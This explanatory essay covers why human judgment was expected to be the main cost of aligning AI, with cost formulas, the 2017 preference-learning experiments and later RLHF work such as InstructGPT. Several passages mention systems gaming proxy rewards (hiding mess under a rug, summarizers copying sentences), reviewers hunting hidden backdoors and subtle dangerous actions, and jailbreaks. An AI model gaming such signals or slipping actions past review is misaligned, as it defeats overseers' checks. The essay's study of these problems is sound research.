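# The cost of human judgment in training AI systems to do what people want

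## Why human judgment was expected to be the main cost

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. Many of its methods rely on human judgment. A person rates something a system has done, and a training process adjusts the system accordingly. Around 2016, some researchers working on such methods began to worry that human judgment would become the main cost of alignment. A computer can practice a task millions of times, which is far more than one person could watch, and paying others to watch would be very expensive. The researchers therefore looked for ways to need less human judgment.

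### Reward, and why training needs so much of it

The worry starts with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. At each step the model, called the policy, receives an observation (the picture on a game screen, say), picks an action, and gets back a number called the reward. Training makes actions more likely if they led to high reward and less likely if they led to low reward, so that over many attempts the policy collects as much reward as it can.

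A single reward carries very little information. A low reward doesn't show what the policy should have done instead, and a high one may be due more to luck than to the latest action. The training algorithm therefore has to average over an enormous number of attempts. This isn't a problem in a video game, because the program already calculates the score at no extra cost.

Most things people want done have no automatic measure of success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to write a formula that uses the robot's sensor readings to give a high score exactly when the egg is well scrambled. A simple formula that roughly fits the goal will often produce behavior that scores well but that nobody wanted. Showing the robot what to do helps in some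 cases, but a person can't easily demonstrate how to move a machine with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. A person can still look at the result and judge whether it is any good.

So a person's judgment replaces the scoreboard. The overseer is whoever or whatever does the judging, which can be a person, a person helped by AI, or a model. Each recorded judgment is called a label, and it is often just a choice of which of two outputs is better.

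Christiano and colleagues call the direct use of human feedback as reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and typically took three to five seconds per pair. As a rough estimate, a thousand hours of play, cut into two-second clips, would give 900,000 pairs to compare. At four seconds a pair, a single training run on one simple task would take 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work for one person. If each comparison took ten minutes, as it might for two long technical answers, the same number would take 150,000 hours. Christiano and colleagues concluded that the amount of feedback had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

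### Prosaic alignment and the need to compete

The people who worried most about the cost of human judgment were proponents of prosaic alignment, the attempt to align advanced AI built with roughly today's machine learning techniques, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Its best-known advocate was Paul Christiano, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and then at the AI company OpenAI. If powerful AI may come from scaling up existing methods, researchers can start on the alignment problem now, since it will not look very different when powerful systems arrive. But scaled-up reinforcement learning needs a reward, and the reward has to reflect what people want.

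Prosaic alignment also had to meet the demanding condition of competitiveness. An aligned system should cost little more than an unaligned one and perform almost as well. If aligned systems are much more expensive, somebody will build an unaligned one and overtake everyone else. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, describes the extra cost as a tax. In the worst case, aligning a system makes it useless, and developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. Christiano saw two responses: make companies and governments willing to pay the tax, or lower it by making algorithms easier to align.

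*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) divides competitiveness into the cost of training a system and the performance of the finished system. Human labels mostly add to the training cost, and while computing has kept getting cheaper, an hour of a person's attention has not. A strict form of the competitiveness requirement says that the share of resources spent on alignment must shrink toward zero as systems grow more powerful. A method that needs more labels for every extra hour the system practices can hardly meet that requirement.

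Hubinger lists three families of methods among the major contenders, and a person sits somewhere in each of them.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets out reward modeling as a research program. People judge a system's behavior, and developers use those judgments as labels to train a reward model that predicts them. The developers then train the policy to score well on the predictions.

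In amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts, handing the parts to AI assistants and combining their answers. Developers then train a faster model to reproduce the result. For every question a person works through, they must use judgment to split it and to combine the answers.

Debate trains two models to argue opposite sides of a question. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which side was more convincing, and that decision determines the reward.

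### The worry in the texts of 2016

Christiano described the cost problem in a 2016 essay, *Efficient feedback*, on the website Arbital. In image classification, researchers label a big set of pictures once, and anyone can use those labels to train any number of models. Feedback on a system's own behavior is harder to reuse. If a system can produce a huge range of outputs, a judgment of one system's output is of little use for training another. If it acts in a complicated environment, it will change that environment and run into situations that no other system has met. Developers may therefore have to gather new judgments for every model, and several times while training each one.

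The essay's running example is a system that answers questions. The cheap way to train it is to collect a database of questions with human-written answers and have the system imitate them. Christiano's objections are practical. This method treats every answer that differs from the human one as worthless, however good it is. The system won't learn to outperform the people who wrote the answers, even on subjects that are easy for it, and it won't learn to admit ignorance when a human would have known the answer. In a long conversation, it may also drift into exchanges unlike anything in the database, where users explain its errors in more detail than a human partner would need.

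Scoring the system's own answers fixes much of this, but those answers change as the system learns, so people have to keep scoring new ones. Christiano thought that the expense limited which techniques anyone could try, and that it was "a particularly hard constraint for AI control". He was using "AI control" to mean what most people now call alignment.

Christiano had two reasons for singling out alignment. First, methods that involve more human interaction seemed to him generally safer, so if interaction stayed expensive, they would lose out to methods that used less of it. Second, the cost was already hindering research, such as work on training systems to explain their own decisions. There are a vast number of possible explanations, and a machine's may look nothing like a human's, so people have to judge the ones the machine actually gives. Christiano knew of no work that trained explanations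 with human feedback, and he thought the expense was a main reason. This second point is only modest evidence, because it is one researcher's account of which experiments he and his colleagues couldn't easily run. We can infer little from it about what a large company could later afford.

The problem got its lasting name, scalable oversight, in June 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed it among five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. Christiano co-wrote the paper with researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI and Stanford. Google's announcement, *Bringing precision to AI safety* (2016), described all five problems as minor at present but important for future systems. Scalable oversight becomes a problem when designers know the right objective, or at least have a way to evaluate it, such as asking a person, but evaluating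 it often is impractical. The system must then extrapolate from a few evaluations, and may do so badly.

Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an office. It should throw away things that probably belong to nobody, such as a stray candy wrapper, and set aside things that somebody may want back, such as a stray cellphone. It could ask the people in the office whether they have lost anything. But it can't ask about every object on the floor, and it has to learn what to do from the few times it does ask.

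Ideally, the designers would know how happy the user would be after inspecting the robot's work in detail for a few hours, but nobody has that much time for each training example. They instead rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Neither signal quite tracks what the user cares about. A robot that pushes the mess under the rug does well on visible dirt, and only a thorough inspection would catch it. Amodei and colleagues therefore connect the time oversight takes to safety, because the less often people can inspect the work thoroughly, the more the training relies on signals that a system can satisfy in the wrong way.

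Human judgment can be limited by time as well as money. Elsewhere in the paper, Amodei and colleagues consider having a person approve any risky action before a system takes it. They note that the system may need to try too many actions for people to check, or may act too quickly for people to judge.

Both texts assume that the expensive judgment would be reliable. A user who spent hours inspecting the office would know whether it was clean. Later definitions dropped this assumption. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. This definition concerns human ability more than cost. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) gives both cost and ability as reasons for the research: frequent human evaluation is expensive,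 and some behavior is too complex for people to evaluate well.

### Three remedies

Researchers proposed to cut the cost in three ways. The simplest is to learn more from each label, so that fewer judgments would produce the same behavior. The Arbital essay recommends active learning, in which the training process sends a person only the cases where a judgment would be most informative. It also recommends combining the few expensive judgments with the plentiful data that nobody has judged. Amodei and colleagues develop this second idea as a research problem called semi-supervised reinforcement learning, drawing on another of Christiano's informal essays, which has the same name. They also suggest that people could sometimes give rough hints about a system's decisions as a whole instead of judging each one.

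Another remedy is to train a model to stand in for the human judge. In the question-answering example, an evaluator would learn to predict people's ratings, and its predictions would train the system. People would still rate a small share of the answers to keep the evaluator up to date. The system could then train on millions of predicted ratings, while people would only need to provide enough labels to train the evaluator. Christiano suspected that this would be harder to get working than it sounds. When he and colleagues tried a version of it on simulated robots and Atari video games in 2017, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment.

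The remaining remedy is to have AI help the person who judges. Amplification supplies assistants that work on parts of a question, and debate supplies an opponent with an incentive to point out flaws. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes that people use systems they have already trained to help them evaluate the next one. Such help was meant to save money by shortening each judgment, and also to make possible some judgments that an unaided person could not make however much they were paid.

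### Optimists and doubters

The optimists claim that human judgment is good enough to train on and that engineering can reduce its cost enough. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2017 that their method had made oversight affordable enough for practical use with the best reinforcement learning systems of the day. Christiano's wider optimism had a looser basis. In AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of solving AI safety on paper in advance at one in three or better. He argued that cleanly stated algorithmic problems tend to be either impossible or solvable within a reasonable time, but he warned that all his numbers were "very made up".

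Some researchers later stopped worrying about cost. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* describes a default view in the field that nobody needs to worry about how many labels a method uses. A developer can pay people for feedback, and a few thousand judgments or a short set of written principles seem to work well enough in practice.

Some critics think cost is the wrong thing to worry about. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, many thought it was probably impossible to align prosaic AI at all. According to Christiano, they saw his proposals as obscuring the core of the problem, while he was not yet convinced that it had such a core. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* argues that he could answer each objection to amplification individually, but that each answer seemed to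 make another difficulty worse. The critic could find no single concrete version of the scheme in which everything worked together. If these critics are right, making labels cheaper would not make the method work.

A narrower doubt is whether people can judge AI systems well enough. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers the mistakes people make from lack of time, attention or care to be tractable. It considers it a fundamental limit that people can give poor feedback on hard examples even with perfect information and plenty of time. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that current techniques rely on human supervision, which won't be reliable once models are better than people. Its author still expects machine learning research to solve the problem, so this doubt doesn't have to lead to MIRI's pessimism.

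The two sides may differ less in practice than in theory. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that researchers should picture cases where they can produce a couple of good labels, but slowly and at great expense, as well as cases where they can't understand at all what a system is doing. It compares producing these labels to finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training. A researcher can find a jailbreak, but each one takes far too long to change the model, test a fresh batch of its behavior and change it again the same day.

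## How to count the cost of oversight

People who disagree about whether human judgment costs too much are often picturing different bills. One person may have in mind a few thousand quick ratings, and another an expert reading every line of a long program. The same formula covers both:

human cost = (number of labels × time per label × hourly pay) + fixed costs

The fixed costs cover writing instructions, training labelers, and checking their work, but some of the checking grows with the number of labels. If a second person repeats one label in ten, the part in brackets rises by 10%. A developer who repeats the labeling for three versions of a model pays for it three times but can reuse most of the instructions.

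### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a policy on ten million episodes, each one complete attempt at a task. If somebody judges every episode for one minute at $20 an hour, the work takes about 167,000 hours and costs about $3.3 million. If the episodes are long pieces of technical work, an expert paid $100 an hour might need an hour to judge each one. Judging them all would then take roughly 5,000 years of full-time work and cost $1 billion.

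Now suppose that 50,000 labels are enough. The quick judgments would cost about $17,000 and the expert ones $5 million. At this scale, the fixed costs can exceed the cost of labeling. Fixed costs of $200,000 would add 6% to the $3.3 million bill, but they would be twelve times the $17,000 bill. The work they cover can also be the hardest part to get right. Barber and Denain, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people who build or buy training tasks for AI models. One founder said that finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality was.

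To compare these bills with the cost of computing, we need a price for an episode. Language models read and write short pieces of text called tokens, and developers sell their output by the million tokens. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) used the $15 per million that customers paid for output from the model Grok 4, since computers used for training could have earned that money instead. They expected a typical training episode to reach 500,000 tokens within a year, which would cost $7.50 at that price. Easier tasks take far fewer tokens. An updated version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 23,000 on each problem from a mathematics contest, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. At the same price, that is about 35 cents per problem, nearly what a rater paid $20 an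 hour earns in a minute.

| For ten million episodes | Short episodes, one-minute judgments | Long episodes, one-hour expert judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $3.5 million | $75 million |
| People, judging every episode | $3.3 million | $1 billion |
| People, giving 50,000 labels | $17,000 | $5 million |

The computing figures are rough. They leave out the cost of updating the model after each batch of episodes, and of everything before this stage of training. On the other hand, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) points out in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that customer prices can easily be three times the developer's computing costs.

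### The ten-times rule

In an online discussion, a commenter asked Christiano why his systems would stay competitive if their overseer cost more to run than other people's reward functions. He replied that the higher cost was fine only if the overseer was used rarely enough during training. If the overseer costs ten times as much to run as the policy, it must run less than a tenth as often.

Suppose judging an episode costs *k* times as much as running it, and the overseer judges a fraction *f* of all episodes. Oversight then costs *k* × *f* times as much as running the policy, and the rule is to keep that product below one. In the example with long episodes, an expert hour costs about 13 times as much as the episode, so the expert may judge at most 7.5% of them. With 50,000 labels, the expert judges 0.5% of episodes, and oversight adds about 7% to the cost of running the policy. In the 2017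 experiments, Christiano and colleagues gathered feedback on less than 1% of interactions, so a judgment could have cost up to a hundred times as much as an interaction without breaking the rule.

A product just below one still nearly doubles the total cost, so the rule is looser than the strict form of competitiveness, in which the share spent on alignment shrinks toward zero. Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning. The rule also works only if a policy can learn well from such rare judgments. The commenter doubted this and suspected that a policy with an expensive overseer would use a rough internal guess at what the overseer wanted to search for good actions.

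There is also an argument against making *k* × *f* as small as possible. Erdil and colleagues assume that a policy attempts each training task 64 times per run and that developers reuse the task in five runs. At $7.50 an attempt, one task uses $2,400 of computing over its life, and a badly made task wastes most of it. They conclude that spending on human work should rise along with spending on computing. Their company sells such tasks, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Greenblatt agrees that spending on human work should rise, but expects developers to spend about a tenth as much on tasks as on the computing to train on them, because they can buy more computing much faster than they can get more skilled human work.

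### What each remedy saves

Learning more from each label reduces the number of labels needed. Using a reward model does too, and could account for the whole drop from ten million labels to 50,000 in the example, though it requires some additional computing.

AI assistance mainly reduces the time a human judge spends on each label. If a model's critique points to the flaw in a program, an expert may need ten minutes to confirm it instead of an hour to find it, which would cut the $5 million bill to about $830,000. Debate and amplification are also meant to save time, and could reduce hourly pay if they let non-experts judge work that previously required an expert. But amplification can increase the number of judgments. If it splits a one-hour question into twelve ten-minute questions, the human work doubles.

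AI feedback, in which a model produces the labels, replaces most of the hourly pay with computing costs. People still have to write the principles the model follows and check its labels against their own, and this checking can cancel the saving. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works out when this happens if the goal is to measure how often a system is right. People label a sample to find out how reliable an AI judge is, and the AI judge then labels many more examples. This is cheaper than using only human labels if the sample can be smaller than the one people would need to measure the system directly, and if a human label costs more than a break-even price. If the sample can't be smaller, the AI judge saves no money, however expensive human labels are.

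### The price of a careful look

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (July 2024), Buck Shlegeris argues that the usual obstacle to oversight is the expense of careful review. A person could eventually understand any one of an AI's actions, but the AI takes too many for people to study each one for that long.

Some actions could be so subtle that reviewing just one would take more than the project's whole budget. But Shlegeris expects much of the risk to come from early systems that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a system would go unnoticed if a developer spent its entire budget reviewing it. The action could still easily escape the review it would actually get. The amount of human labor a developer chooses to spend on each action determines how subtle a problem the reviewers can catch.

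In an example from the comments, an AI told to fix a bug writes some code, tests it and submits the change. A reviewer must decide how good the change is and whether it adds a security hole, which may mean reading parts of the surrounding program, the AI's tests and perhaps the full record of its work. One commenter asked whether "understanding" an action meant knowing the best solution. The reply was that the reviewer only has to know how good the proposed solution is. Some tasks require even less understanding. For an AI that solves mazes, it's probably enough to check where it ends up and how efficient its route was.

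On this view, oversight methods should be compared by the quality they deliver for a given amount of human time. Shlegeris wanted experiments on how quality changes as reviewers get more resources, for example when they search code for deliberately hidden backdoors.

He also suggested that the best strategy for training early powerful systems might be to collect far fewer labels and spend much more on each. This would make sense if larger models learn more from each label. The $5 million in the example buys 50,000 one-hour judgments, but it could instead buy 2,500 judgments of twenty hours each. A commenter pointed to a study in which larger reinforcement learning models needed less experience. Shlegeris found the study useful, though it involved several agents learning together.

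Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, compared ways to split a budget between unreliable and accurate labels. They set hypothetical prices of $1 for an accurate label and 10 cents for an unreliable one produced by a small language model. On five yes-or-no classification tasks, they trained a larger model on the unreliable labels first and then on the accurate ones. Buying only unreliable labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, and buying only accurate ones worked best with $1,024 or more. Between those amounts, a mixture worked best.

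The size of the trained model also mattered. On exam questions from many subjects, neither 256 nor 1,024 accurate labels reliably brought out what an 8-billion-parameter model knew, but they brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew. This fits Shlegeris's suggestion, although Mallen and Belrose call their evidence on model size weak. Their tasks also resemble text that the models had already seen in bulk, whereas an expert looking for a subtle flaw in unfamiliar code needs something quite different from the model.

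Better labels aren't always worth the extra cost. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) proves that labeling more examples once each is the best way to use a fixed budget of noisy labels to find which of two classifiers is more accurate. It beats labeling fewer examples several times and taking the majority vote. That result is about comparing finished systems, and it doesn't cover improving a label by giving one person more time to think.

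### Waiting and scarcity

The formula leaves out two costs, one of which is the cost of waiting. Shlegeris distinguishes between oversight that produces too few labels for the money and oversight that produces them too late. If people must approve risky actions before an AI takes them, the AI sits idle until they do. Late labels also make training worse when the policy keeps changing, because they may describe behavior that the policy no longer shows. Waiting can cost more than the reviewers do. If a review takes three days and the computers reserved for training cost $1 million a day, the delay costs $3 million.

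The formula also leaves out scarcity. It treats hourly pay as fixed, but a developer who needs many qualified people at once will have to pay more, and may run out of them. To finish ten million expert hours in three months, a developer would need about 20,000 experts working full time. *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* rejects the common view that developers can always pay for more feedback. It predicts, without giving a calculation, that all the available human labor won't be enough for robust alignment.

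*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes what happens when human capacity can't grow in time. In its example, programs check 20% of the AI's output and people have time to check half of the rest, so 60% gets checked. If the output doubles while the number of people stays the same, the share checked falls to 40%. The human wage bill doesn't change, so anyone who looked only at spending would miss the problem.

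### Three meanings of "main cost"

"Main cost" most plainly means the largest item in the budget. In the example, human work is by far the largest item if experts judge every long episode, and a minor one if they give 50,000 labels. What developers actually spend on human work is a separate question, but it would have to be very large to exceed what they spend on computing. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The $1 billion bill for ten million expert hours would be about a tenth of that.

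Human judgment could also be the step that most limits progress. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI-driven discovery, shows that when checking a candidate result costs much more than generating it, the pace of discovery depends mainly on how much a developer can check. If generating a candidate costs $1 and checking it costs $99, then making generation free lets the same budget cover only 1% more candidates. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* applies the same reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, to time. Suppose a safety project needs 20 weeks of work at human speed and 13 weeks for people to understand and verify the results. The project would take 14 weeks with an AI that works 20 times as fast as people, and a little over 13 weeks with one that works 500 times as fast.

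The remaining meaning of "cost of oversight" is the item that grows fastest as AI systems become more capable. Two 2026 papers model how such costs change but don't measure them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of automating a task falls as computing advances, while the cost of verifying the result depends on limited human time and on how long the consequences take to appear. *The Novelty Bottleneck* has a more hopeful result for routine work that a program can check, where human effort stays roughly constant however large the task. For other work, effort grows in proportion to the size of the task. Automatic checks slow this growth but don't stop it, because somebody still has to specify whatever is new.

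*Expenditure on Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect people to account for a larger share of the cost. On current evidence, AI agents can mostly either do a task more cheaply than humans or not do it at all. Suppose an agent does for $5 a task that used to take an engineer four hours. A half-hour review at $100 an hour then costs $50, ten times as much as the agent's work, and by Christiano's rule the engineer can review fewer than one task in ten.

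The fastest-growing cost in a budget can stay small for years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If a developer's spending on computing grew at that rate, and its spending on human judgment started at 1% of that amount and grew eightfold a year, the two would take between six and seven years to become equal.

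## How a learned reward model stands in for the human judge

In the worked example, 50,000 labels could replace ten million if a reward model, a neural network trained on the 50,000, scored the remaining episodes. Training a policy this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From a comparison to a score

First, the policy produces two outputs, such as two answers to the same question or two short clips of a game, and a person picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons in their 2017 experiments because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores.

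The reward model has to turn these choices into numbers. It takes in an output and gives back a score, *r*. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Here exp(x) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding five points to both leaves it unchanged. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of who will win. If the outputs are video clips, a clip's *r* is the sum of the scores of all its moments, so a judgment of a whole clip can teach the model to score single moments.

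Training adjusts the reward model to make its predictions fit the labels. It does this by reducing a quantity called the loss, averaged over all the labels:

loss = −log P(the output the person chose)

The loss is close to zero if the model confidently predicted the person's choice, and large if it confidently predicted the opposite.

Suppose the model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The formula puts the chance that a person prefers A at 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. Training then adjusts both scores, and the adjustment is larger when the choice was unlikely. With a step size of 0.5, the predicted probability of A would rise from 73% to 78% if the person chose A, and fall to 57% if they chose B.

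Under this formula, a single careless click can produce a large loss. If A leads by ten points, the model gives B a chance of about 1 in 22,000, and choosing B by mistake produces a loss of 10. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. B then always has at least a 5% chance, which caps the loss at about 3.

Once the reward model works, the policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the model's score as the reward. With language models, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

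training reward = r(output) − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

The developer chooses β. If β is 0.05 and the policy has become 22,000 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain answer, the penalty for that answer is half a point. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text that people have judged. On text unlike this, the scores become unreliable, and training hard against them leads to overoptimization.

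### Why one label goes a long way

If a person's judgment served directly as the reward, it would apply only to the output that person judged. A reward model calculates every score with the same network, so a label that changes the network also changes the scores of outputs that nobody has judged. For example, if people keep preferring clips in which a robot stands upright, the model can learn to give upright postures high scores. It can then score millions of later moments, which requires some computing but no human time.

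This only helps if the reward model learns what people cared about. The 2017 experiments tested whether it could learn this from a small number of labels.

### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task had a built-in score, which the researchers hid from the policy and used to measure how well it had learned. Contractors received a short description of the task and then compared clips. For the Atari games, they first had to play the game for five minutes.

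On the robot tasks, 700 human labels per task were enough for the policy to do nearly as well as one trained on the true score. Results were more mixed on the Atari games, which used 5,500 labels each. The policy improved substantially on most games and matched or beat training on the true score on some. In *Qbert* it never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game *Enduro*, human labels worked better than the true score. A policy that acts at random seldom overtakes another car and so seldom scores, but the contractors also rewarded progress toward overtaking. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences may be chance.

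The researchers also tried simulated labels that always agreed with the hidden score. Human labels were noisier than these but still useful. On the robot tasks, a human label was between half as useful as a simulated one and equally useful. On Atari, human labels often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels.

The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot, a behavior with no built-in score. One of the researchers taught it with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. Meanwhile, the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for a backflip by hand. It worked, but the flip was much less elegant.

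Christiano and colleagues claimed that their method reduced the need for human interaction roughly a thousandfold. In the abstract of the conference version, they wrote that people judged about 0.1% of interactions. The Atari figures suggest a smaller reduction. One training run lasted 50 million steps, and the 5,500 labels each covered two 25-step clips, for a total of 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of the run. That is about a 180-fold reduction compared with judging every clip once.

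The researchers estimated that a day of computing for one Atari run cost about $25, and that five hours of labeling at the US minimum wage cost about $36. At the same pace and wage, judging every clip would have taken about 1,000 hours and cost over $7,000. The five hours of labeling still cost about 1.4 times as much as the computing, narrowly missing Christiano's condition that oversight should cost less in total than running the policy. Because the two costs had become comparable, the researchers saw diminishing returns from cutting the number of labels further. Their reasoning depends on the labels being cheap, since nearly anyone could provide one in a few seconds.

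### From games to language models

OpenAI researchers soon applied the method to text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Much of the labelers' work was reading the original passage, so they picked the best of four outputs, which gave several comparisons for each passage they read.

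Teaching a model style took relatively few human labels. People preferred the continuations of a model trained with 5,000 labels to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness, and using 20,000 labels did no better. The models trained to summarize used up to 60,000 labels. For both style and summarization, the policy trained on two million episodes, each a single piece of text.

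Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit summaries with larger models and more careful labeling. They collected 64,832 comparisons and trained each policy for a million episodes. People preferred their smaller model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8, so more computing could partly replace labels.

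InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, extended the method from single tasks to almost anything customers asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first provided good answers to about 13,000 prompts as training examples. They then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts to train the reward model. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings yielded at least 199,000 comparisons, less any ties. The last stage used no human labels. The policy answered another 31,000 prompts repeatedly, for 256,000 episodes in total, and the reward model scored the answers.

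The result was a strong argument that alignment could be cheap. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, imitating the demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computing and reinforcement learning took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day.) Training GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so the two stages added less than 2%. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the total cost, including data collection and experimental runs, was also a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. They concluded that, for their customers, investing in aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

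Over these five years, however, each label came to support far fewer reward evaluations:

| Experiment | Human labels | Reward evaluations in one training run | Evaluations per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games, Christiano and colleagues | 5,500 | 50 million | 9,100 |
| Writing style, Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 | 2 million | 400 |
| Summaries, Ziegler and colleagues | 60,000 | 2 million | 33 |
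| Summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 | 1 million | 15 |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 33,207 rankings | 256,000 | 8 |

The rows aren't fully comparable. In the Atari games the reward model scored every step, about fifteen times per second of play, while in the language experiments it scored each finished text once. A language model can also already write at the start of training, so it needs fewer attempts than a policy that begins by pressing buttons at random. Even so, the table shows that the method doesn't always give the thousandfold saving of 2017. Judging answers to every kind of request takes many more labels than judging whether a robot is moving to the right.

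The last column also leaves out reuse between training runs. Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes against a single reward model. They also used its scores to choose between versions of other models and to decide a contest between two researchers to write the better prompt for GPT-3. A human judge would have had to evaluate a new set of outputs each time.

The reward model was also a fair substitute for a new judge. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

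### What the reward model did not save

A reward model reduces the number of labels needed, but someone still has to find the labelers, explain the task and check the work. This went badly for Ziegler and colleagues. On questions with four options, where random guessing would give 25% agreement, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the hired labelers only 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on Reddit summaries. The summarizing models learned mostly to copy whole sentences from the original text. Labelers preferred these copies to human-written summaries of Reddit posts 96% of the time, possibly because they could check accuracy quickly by looking for copied sentences, a shortcut that the reward model learned along with their preferences.

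Stiennon and colleagues responded by putting much more work into each label. They first made many comparisons themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early labelers, and wrote instructions for the rest. New labelers went through paid training, and the researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool to let the researchers compare answers. The researchers also ran a chat room, held office hours and fired the weakest performers. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on a test set, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another.

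The InstructGPT researchers screened candidates for labeling work on how well they recognized sensitive text, ranked answers and wrote tactful replies. They kept changing the labeling instructions as they worked out what they wanted to measure. During training, they told labelers to put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The reward model was trained on labels that followed the earlier priorities, so it could score any number of new answers by those priorities but could not adjust to the later ones on its own.

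A reward model also doesn't make each human judgment any quicker. In 2017 a comparison took three to five seconds. Stiennon and colleagues reported that their training set took thousands of labeler hours. Even 2,000 hours would come to nearly two minutes per comparison, over twenty times as long. Labelers spent some of that time writing down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post, a step meant to improve quality. InstructGPT's answers could run to 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Reading nine answers of that length to rank them would take nearly half an hour, though most answers were probably far shorter. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each, which made it harder to notice where people disagreed.

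### Reward models in 2026

Several technical accounts from 2026 describe how developers outside the leading AI companies use reward models. These accounts are weak evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do, because those companies may work quite differently.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes fitting a reward model and then training a policy against it as the standard framework for RLHF. The main alternative it names is direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs, without a separate reward model.

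Human preference has become one source of reward among several, and some developers do without it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that preference training works well for shaping a model's taste but poorly for making it correct. According to the guide, developers often skip it for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage in which every prompt came with an automatic check. The developers therefore used verifiable rewards and never trained a reward model, whose errors could have misled the policy.

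Developers who train on human preferences may no longer ask people for the scores. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes four groups of reinforcement learning data, which cover human preference, instruction following, tool use and safety. A language model acts as the judge and scores the human preference group.

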